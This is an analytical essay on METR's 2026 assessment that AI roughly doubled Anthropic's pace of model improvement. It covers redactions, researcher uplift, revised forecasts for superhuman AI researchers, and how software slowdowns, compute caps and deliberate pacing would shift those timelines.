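The delay makes little difference at today's pace. If software efficiency grows threefold a year, a model trained with methods that are three months old is behind by a factor of only 1.3. During an intelligence explosion in which efficiency grew tenfold a month, a three-month delay would put it behind by a factor of 1,000. The AI Futures Project found that the change makes very fast progress after the AC less likely. The change also lets the model estimate how much a policy that restricts compute would slow AI development, even if researchers kept finding better algorithms.

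## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic and the forecasts it changed

According to Lifland and colleagues, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast in August 2026 was Kokotajlo's, which gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making overall AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that implies a speedup of about that size.

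If AI is already speeding up research, its help accounts for part of the slope of the recent trend in time horizons. Extrapolating that trend assumes that this help will keep progress just as fast in future.

### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations.

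METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also learned when most Anthropic employees got access to each model. Those dates are more useful than release dates for judging the pace of research, because a model can help build its successor before being released.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent pace as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

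The interval understates the uncertainty because it comes from a single way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

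METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In the growth identity, that leaves faster algorithmic progress or a higher elasticity. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, half of it is due to the acceleration, and AI accounts for 80% of that half, or 40% of Anthropic's current progress.

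The word "current" matters too, because METR thinks other factors also influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that had most informed METR's conclusions, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

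Someone extrapolating time horizons could use the estimates of algorithmic progress to separate the contributions of software and compute at one leading company.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly METR looked for them or what it would have counted as one. The reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are missing too. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

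That judgment deserves some weight because METR saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, and because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, another well-informed outsider, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's public statements were less informative than its private ones. Brinsa reports that in August the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold. Naam calls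 the redactions irresponsible because Anthropic expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and contrasts them with the detailed data OpenAI has released about its internal AI use.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the pace of all AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the overall speedup in three steps.

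If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, the rate of software progress has to more than double to make up the difference. Cotra suggests it must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to a software share of 50% to 67%.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, quadrupling labour only doubles the speed of software progress, so the required increase in labour is the square of the speedup. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for software progress, which implies 4 to 9 times for labour. With the weight of 0.67 on labour that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI, the labour range would be only about 3 to 5 times.

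Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that after several months of accelerated progress the necessary uplift is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold from their internal models. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day, which would help far more than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher.

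Earlier estimates were much lower. Thomas Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, published in METR's *Notes* in July, starts from Anthropic's report that contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speedup of engineering at 1.6 times and that of all AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2. Applying Cotra's steps forwards to the engineering speedup gives nearly the same result. The square root of 1.6 is 1.26, and with a software share of 60% to 80%, all AI progress becomes 1.16 to 1.21 times as fast. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much AI helps researchers, and much less about how much that help speeds up progress.

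### A feedback inside the fitted slope

METR measured Anthropic's capability scores, not its time horizons, so applying the result to horizons takes an extra assumption. Suppose that the recent 3.6-month doubling time already includes a 1.7-fold speedup of all AI progress. Without AI's help, horizons would double every 6.1 months. The next two years then depend on what happens to the speedup:

| Speedup of all AI progress due to AI | Doublings in two years | 50% horizon, starting from 40 hours |
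|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 1.7 to 3 | 9.2 | About 12 work-years |
| Stays at 1.7 | 6.7 | About 2 work-years |
| Falls steadily from 1.7 to 1 | 5.3 | About 9 work-months |

A straight line on METR's chart corresponds to the middle row. The example overstates how much AI contributed to the past trend, since AI helped much less during most of the period that the 3.6-month figure covers. But all three rows start from the same slope, so a good fit to past data can't show which forecast is right.

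The middle row is less neutral than it may look, because it requires AI's help to keep growing. Suppose research effort used to triple every year, labour and experimental compute matter equally, and AI then doubles the pace of software progress. Doubling the pace takes a fourfold increase in labour at first. After a year at the faster pace, ideas are so much harder to find that it takes a 36-fold increase. The uplift has to grow ninefold a year to keep software progress at twice its old speed.

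Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April and about 12 in November. If the two figures are comparable, which is doubtful, uplift has been growing nearly sevenfold a year, and the speedup would slowly fade. If research effort used to double every year rather than triple, uplift would need to grow only fourfold a year to sustain the speedup, so progress would accelerate.

A forecaster can also count AI's contribution twice. Someone who fits a 3.6-month doubling time to recent data and then applies a 1.7-fold speedup gets 2.1 months, but the data already reflect that speedup. The AI Futures Project corrected an error of this kind in August. Such double counting mattered less when AI's contribution was small.

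### The AI Futures Project's new dates

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's findings that AI was making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives about the same figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9-fold estimate is 0.72, for a speedup of 1.72. Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If software accounts for 60% of AI progress, the speedup means that software progress is 2.2 times as fast. On Cotra's assumptions, that takes almost five times as much labour, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

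They estimate that a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. An SAR is good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. All the authors now think that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AIs will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

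They used several methods, which differ in how they treat automation:

| Method | Forecast for SAR | Treatment of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste | July or September 2027 | No further speedup |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Not modelled |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No effect on the pace of progress |
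| Extend the trend in how much uplift each index point adds | July or December 2027 | Extends a trend in AI's help |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes a software-only singularity |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Simulates the feedback |

The first three methods only extend a trend line, but they still depend on assumptions about automation because the recent pace of progress already includes AI's help. The research taste method, for example, assumes that AIs will keep getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments at the pace of the past year. The line would be too steep if AI's help faded and too shallow if that help grew.

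Davidson's model includes the feedback, but the date it predicts depends on the assumption that AI can keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about that assumption, so the model shows how fast AI progress could be, but not how likely that pace is.

The filtered model keeps the AI Futures Model's equations and parameter distributions. The forecasters run many simulations and keep only those that show about a 1.7-fold speedup of all AI progress in November 2026. The median date for SAR in the remaining simulations is February 2027, several months earlier than the research taste method gives. The date is earlier because AIs in these simulations usually have better research taste already, matching that of a median human researcher, and because automation speeds up progress further.

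The filter's results are quite sensitive to the conditions it uses. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most runs that met only the November condition. The rise is still very fast, since the part of the speedup above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. If that continued, by May 2027 all AI progress would be about 3.5 times as fast as it would be without AI.

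A larger problem is that the filter keeps only simulations that were very unlikely under the model. Filtering is a sensible correction if the model was wrong because of a bad parameter value. But if something outside the model caused Anthropic's acceleration, the remaining simulations match it for the wrong reason, and their dates for SAR would mean little. The agreement between the methods doesn't help much either, because most depend on measurements or reports from Anthropic.

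The forecasters considered changes to both the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong. One leading candidate is that the model underestimates how much AIs just below the Automated Coder level, which fall just short of replacing a company's engineers, contribute to coding. It could easily do so because it assumes steeply diminishing returns to coding labour. METR's findings suggest that AI 2027 was closer to the truth about AI's help before full automation than *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* was.

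### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but developers also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers growth in experimental compute a likely driver of the acceleration. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally. On that assumption, if Anthropic had twice the experimental compute that the old trend implied, half as large an uplift to researchers from AI would explain the same progress. If software accounts for 60% of AI progress, the extra compute alone would make overall progress about 1.25 times as fast, a quarter of the way to a doubling.

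The source of the speedup matters for forecasts because a speedup from extra experimental compute lasts only as long as the company can keep adding chips faster than before, while AI researchers might build better AI researchers, which would speed up progress further.

nostalgebraist, who suspects a delayed boost from reinforcement learning, adds an argument from the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, but the best models from any developer did not speed up twice. If AI-driven research had doubled the pace on top of the earlier boost, they should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024.

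The time horizon data are consistent with this objection. The longest measured horizon rose from about five hours in November 2025 to about a work week a year later. That is three doublings at four months each, no faster than the pace since 2024. The objection doesn't refute METR's attribution, because AI's help could have made up for a fading boost from reinforcement learning. But the public time horizon data provide no independent sign of the acceleration.

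A temporary jump at Claude Mythos could also account for part of the change. Todd and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* both suggest that extra compute may explain the jump. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits well. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase in the growth rate, it would have sped up all AI progress by a factor of 1.5 rather than 1.7. A jump alone fits badly once the chart includes Anthropic's newest internal models. Mowshowitz notes that adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

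Even if METR is right about the cause, AECI mostly measures tasks with clear answers. An SAR must also decide which experiments are worth running, and METR says the link between its benchmark results and broader abilities is uncertain. Those results are therefore better evidence that AI speeds up coding and other checkable parts of research than that AI will soon run the whole process.

Tadepalli makes a similar objection to the forecasts beyond SAR. People with long timelines often doubt that automating AI research would quickly lead to AIs that outperform experts in every field, since progress in other fields may depend on data that developers can't collect quickly. METR studied research inside one AI company, so its assessment gives these people little reason to change their minds about how quickly such AIs would follow SAR, even if it should greatly change when they expect SAR itself.

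## The same software slowdown applied to each forecast

Most time horizon forecasts have no obvious way to include an expected slowdown in software progress. The table compares how the forecasts treat algorithmic progress.

| Forecast | Where algorithmic progress enters | Can a user vary it? | What drives it | What else stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors; the Direct Approach | As a separate rate | Yes | Time, up to a limit in the Direct Approach | The effective compute that AGI requires |
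| Davidson's takeoff model | As the result of simulated research | Yes, through the returns to research | Research effort by people and AIs | The effective compute that AGI requires |
| METR's trend line | Inside the slope | No | Time | The product of elasticity and input growth |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Inside the slope, with a temporary boost | Only by choosing another doubling time | Time, and reinforcement learning's share of training | The seven-month long-run trend |
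| AI 2027 | Inside the first doubling time, then in a multiplier for AI's help | Only the later speedups and slowdowns | Time, then AI's help | The 10% by which doublings shorten, if they do |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Inferred from experimental compute | Only through the returns to research | Experimental compute | The elasticity, and training's share of research compute |
| AI Futures Model | As the result of simulated research | Yes, through inputs and returns | Staff, AI coders, experiments and research taste | The effective compute that an AC requires |
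| Kwa's simpler model | As a starting rate, then simulated | Yes | Labour, compute and automation | Yearly growth in staff and compute |

METR's trend line has no setting for software, so the user has to work out a new slope separately.

### Eight more doublings

The growth identity gives the new slope. If *n* doublings remain, each takes *D* months at the current pace, the software share is *s*, and software progress slows by a fraction *r*, then

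waiting time = *n* × *D* / (1 − *s* × *r*)

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, eight doublings take 28.8 months and raise a 40-hour horizon to just over five work-years. If compute keeps growing as before, a software slowdown lengthens the wait:

| Software share | Software progress halves | Software progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 months | 36 months |
| 50% | 38.4 months | 57.6 months |
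| 80% | 48 months | 144 months |

Halving here means half as many doublings of efficiency a year, so threefold annual growth becomes 1.7-fold. The calculation assumes that the elasticity is constant and that the inputs are independent, meaning that whatever slows software does not affect compute growth.

The software share matters much more if software progress stops than if it halves. The algorithmic rates that Whitfill and colleagues inferred allow shares from about 33% to 73%. Over that range, eight doublings take 34 to 45 months if software progress halves and 43 to 107 months if it stops.

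The forecast also has to use software's current share of progress. Suppose software supplied 60% of progress before AI began to help with research, and AI then made overall progress 1.7 times as fast by speeding up software alone. Software would now supply 76%. If software progress then stopped, eight doublings would take 122 months, but a forecaster using the old share would expect 72.

METR's chart would not reveal a slowdown quickly either. If software accounts for 50% of the growth in time horizons, halving software progress lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 to 4.8 months. After a year, the horizon would be shorter than on the old trend by a factor of 1.8, which is still within METR's usual error of a factor of two. If software progress stopped completely, the gap after a year would be a factor of 3.2, but the doubling time would be about seven months, which is also what *METR Time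 Horizons* predicts once the reinforcement learning boost ends. Readers could not tell from the chart alone which of the two had caused the slowdown.

### Four structures, one slowdown

The other structures respond differently. The next table gives the wait for eight doublings when software and compute each supply about half of current progress:

| | Plain exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter | Algorithms follow experimental compute | AI speeds up research |
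|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 28.8 months | 20.5 months | 28.8 months | 19.5 months |
| Software progress halves | 38.4 months | 27.3 months | 38.1 months | 28.8 months |
| Software progress stops | 57.6 months | 41 months | 56.2 months | 57.6 months |

When each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 36 months. If software accounts for half the growth in effective compute, a complete stop in software progress would halve that growth. Every doubling would take twice as long, and the limit would move to 72 months. Halving software progress would move it only to 48 months. Someone who accepts the superexponential curve will therefore still expect very long horizons soon, unless growth in effective compute nearly stops.

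This treats the shortening as a result of AI progress, as Lifland and Jurkovic do, rather than of time. Their original model had no setting for scarcer ideas, and according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they had not noticed the omission.

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, software progress can slow without a slowdown in compute growth only if research returns fall. The ratio λ/β measures those returns. Halving it from 0.95 to 0.475 lowers 1 + λ/β from 1.95 to 1.475, which slows horizon growth by about 24%, much as in the plain exponential. If software progress slows because compute growth halves, training runs also grow more slowly, and eight doublings of the horizon take 57.6 months.

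The last column assumes that AI's help doubles the pace of software progress with every four doublings of the horizon. Halving software progress then makes the wait 47% longer, compared with 33% on the plain exponential, because the AIs that would have sped up research also arrive later.

The delay also depends on when the slowdown happens. If software progress stops after four of the eight doublings, the delay in completing all eight is 14.4 months for the plain exponential, about eight months for the curve with shrinking doubling times, and 21 months for the forecast in which AI speeds up research. The last delay is the longest because software supplies two thirds of all progress by then.

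A temporary slowdown delays the forecasts much less. Halving software progress for one year delays the plain exponential by three months and the version with AI research by 3.3 months. AI's help with research starts growing again after that year, and compute continues to grow during it.

### What could slow software down

Researchers could run short of good ideas, which would raise β in the models. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, once AI has fully automated AI research, progress accelerates only if the returns to software research, *r*, are above 1. These returns fall as the easy improvements run out, as additional researchers working in parallel contribute less, and as software approaches its maximum efficiency. A moderate rise in β could therefore make progress slow down instead of accelerate.

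Kwa's simpler model for METR gives some idea of the effect on dates. The two things that delay automation most in the model are faster-rising research difficulty and slower conversion of capability into automated work. Even so, a β of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range of 0.3 to 1, moves the median date for 99% automation of AI research only from 2032 to 2034. Kwa expects a date after 2036 only if both problems are severe, or if developers slow down deliberately or "hit a wall". They would hit a wall only if growth in compute and staff slowed around 2030, nobody found a better architecture, and companies found nothing new worth using more compute for.

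Ideas for overcoming certain limitations of current AIs might also be scarce. In a December 2025 piece for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo found two such limitations especially plausible: current AIs learn little from experience after training, and they need far more data than people do. But Kokotajlo was not sure that AIs must overcome either one before they can greatly speed up research, and expected solutions soon after that speedup. A forecaster who thinks these limitations must be overcome first should expect a slowdown before AI helps much with research.

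A shortage of experimental compute would slow software progress even if researchers had plenty of ideas. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, should be ready in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began.

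Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under this formula, halving research compute while keeping the same staff slows software progress by 27% at first. Tadepalli also argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. On this account, AI itself explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's guess of 80%. This also weakens the assumption that the inputs are independent, since scarce chips would limit how much a company gains from better AI researchers.

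Slower hiring has a smaller effect under most assumptions. In Kwa's model, human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the slowdown in hiring would eventually cut software growth by about 41% with Tadepalli's weight of 0.55 on labour, or about 17% with a weight of 0.25, which is within Kwa's range. At a 50% software share, horizon growth would fall by 20% with the higher weight or 8% with the lower one. AI labour could offset some of this slowdown, and Kwa found that the weight on labour makes little difference to the date because automation expands labour quickly.

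The effect of a chip shortage on research also depends on when it begins. In an informal run of the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's parameters, an AC normally arrived in 2030. Stopping all growth in training and experimental compute at the start of 2027 delayed it to 2039, but doing so at the start of 2029 delayed it only to March 2031. The loss builds up gradually because the developer keeps the chips it already has.

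### Takeoff with a tenth of the compute

A sudden cut in compute differs from slower growth because the developer loses chips it already uses. A July 2026 analysis based on the AI Futures Model examined a tenfold cut in research and development compute, spread proportionally over experiments, AI researchers and training runs. It estimated that progress between two capability milestones would take about six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8) as it would for a developer whose compute and labour stay frozen at their existing level. The factor therefore excludes the delay from the freeze itself.

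Much like the August version of the AI Futures Model, the analysis applies each algorithm only to training after its discovery. The usual method, which multiplies all past training compute by today's software efficiency, handles a sudden cut badly. Either the cut reduces the past total, and the developer instantly loses capability even though it still has its best model, or the total stays the same and the method understates the cut's effect.

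The slowdown factor *N* then follows in three steps. A tenfold cut reduces research effort by some factor *m*, which is less than ten because experiments have diminishing returns. The developer also trains with a tenth of the chips for *N* times as long, so to reach the same capability it needs software 10/*N* times as efficient. Finding that extra efficiency uses up easier ideas, which slows research by a further factor of (10/*N*)^β. Putting these together gives

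*N* = *m* × (10/*N*)^β, or *N* = (*m* × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

The AI Futures Project assumes that tenfold more experimental compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5. With *m* = 2.5 and β = 1, *N* is 5. *N* would be 2.5 if ideas never got harder to find, and would approach 10 if they got harder extremely fast. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which time horizon trends do not show.

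The method treats all training as one continuous run. Real developers sometimes start again from scratch, which takes much longer with few chips, so a real cut in compute would probably slow progress somewhat more than estimated.

### Anthropic's delay and other deliberate slowdowns

Lifland and Jurkovic excluded any slowdown that governments or the companies themselves might impose. By late 2026, that exclusion had become a limitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that developers should slow down enough to steer AI safely, though he calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable.

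Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

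The two judgments are compatible, because six weeks is a long time to give a competitor, but Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year, the run that begins in January can use methods about 20% more efficient than those available six weeks earlier. Lifland's estimate covers only the pretraining delay, but a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would slow software progress directly.

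Rules about the use of AI in research could delay progress more. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Lifland's median estimates assume that the waiting period applies throughout takeoff:

| Waiting period | Delay to an SAR | Delay to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work |
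|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The figures for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. In a forecast like AI 2027, a waiting period would lower the progress multiplier without changing the human-driven trend, so it would have little effect if AI contributed little to research.

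In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the compute that companies may use to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example company, capabilities research uses 64% of all compute, so the cap would cut that share by a factor of 4.3. With the same research returns and β = 1, the July formula implies that progress would be about 2.8 times slower.

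A cap slows progress immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period come later, according to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly finds that a fixed cap adds most of its time at relatively low capability levels. This fits the July analysis, in which the slowdown factor hardly depends on capability. Lengthening every stage by roughly the same factor adds the most months where progress was already slowest, before AI research has sped up much.
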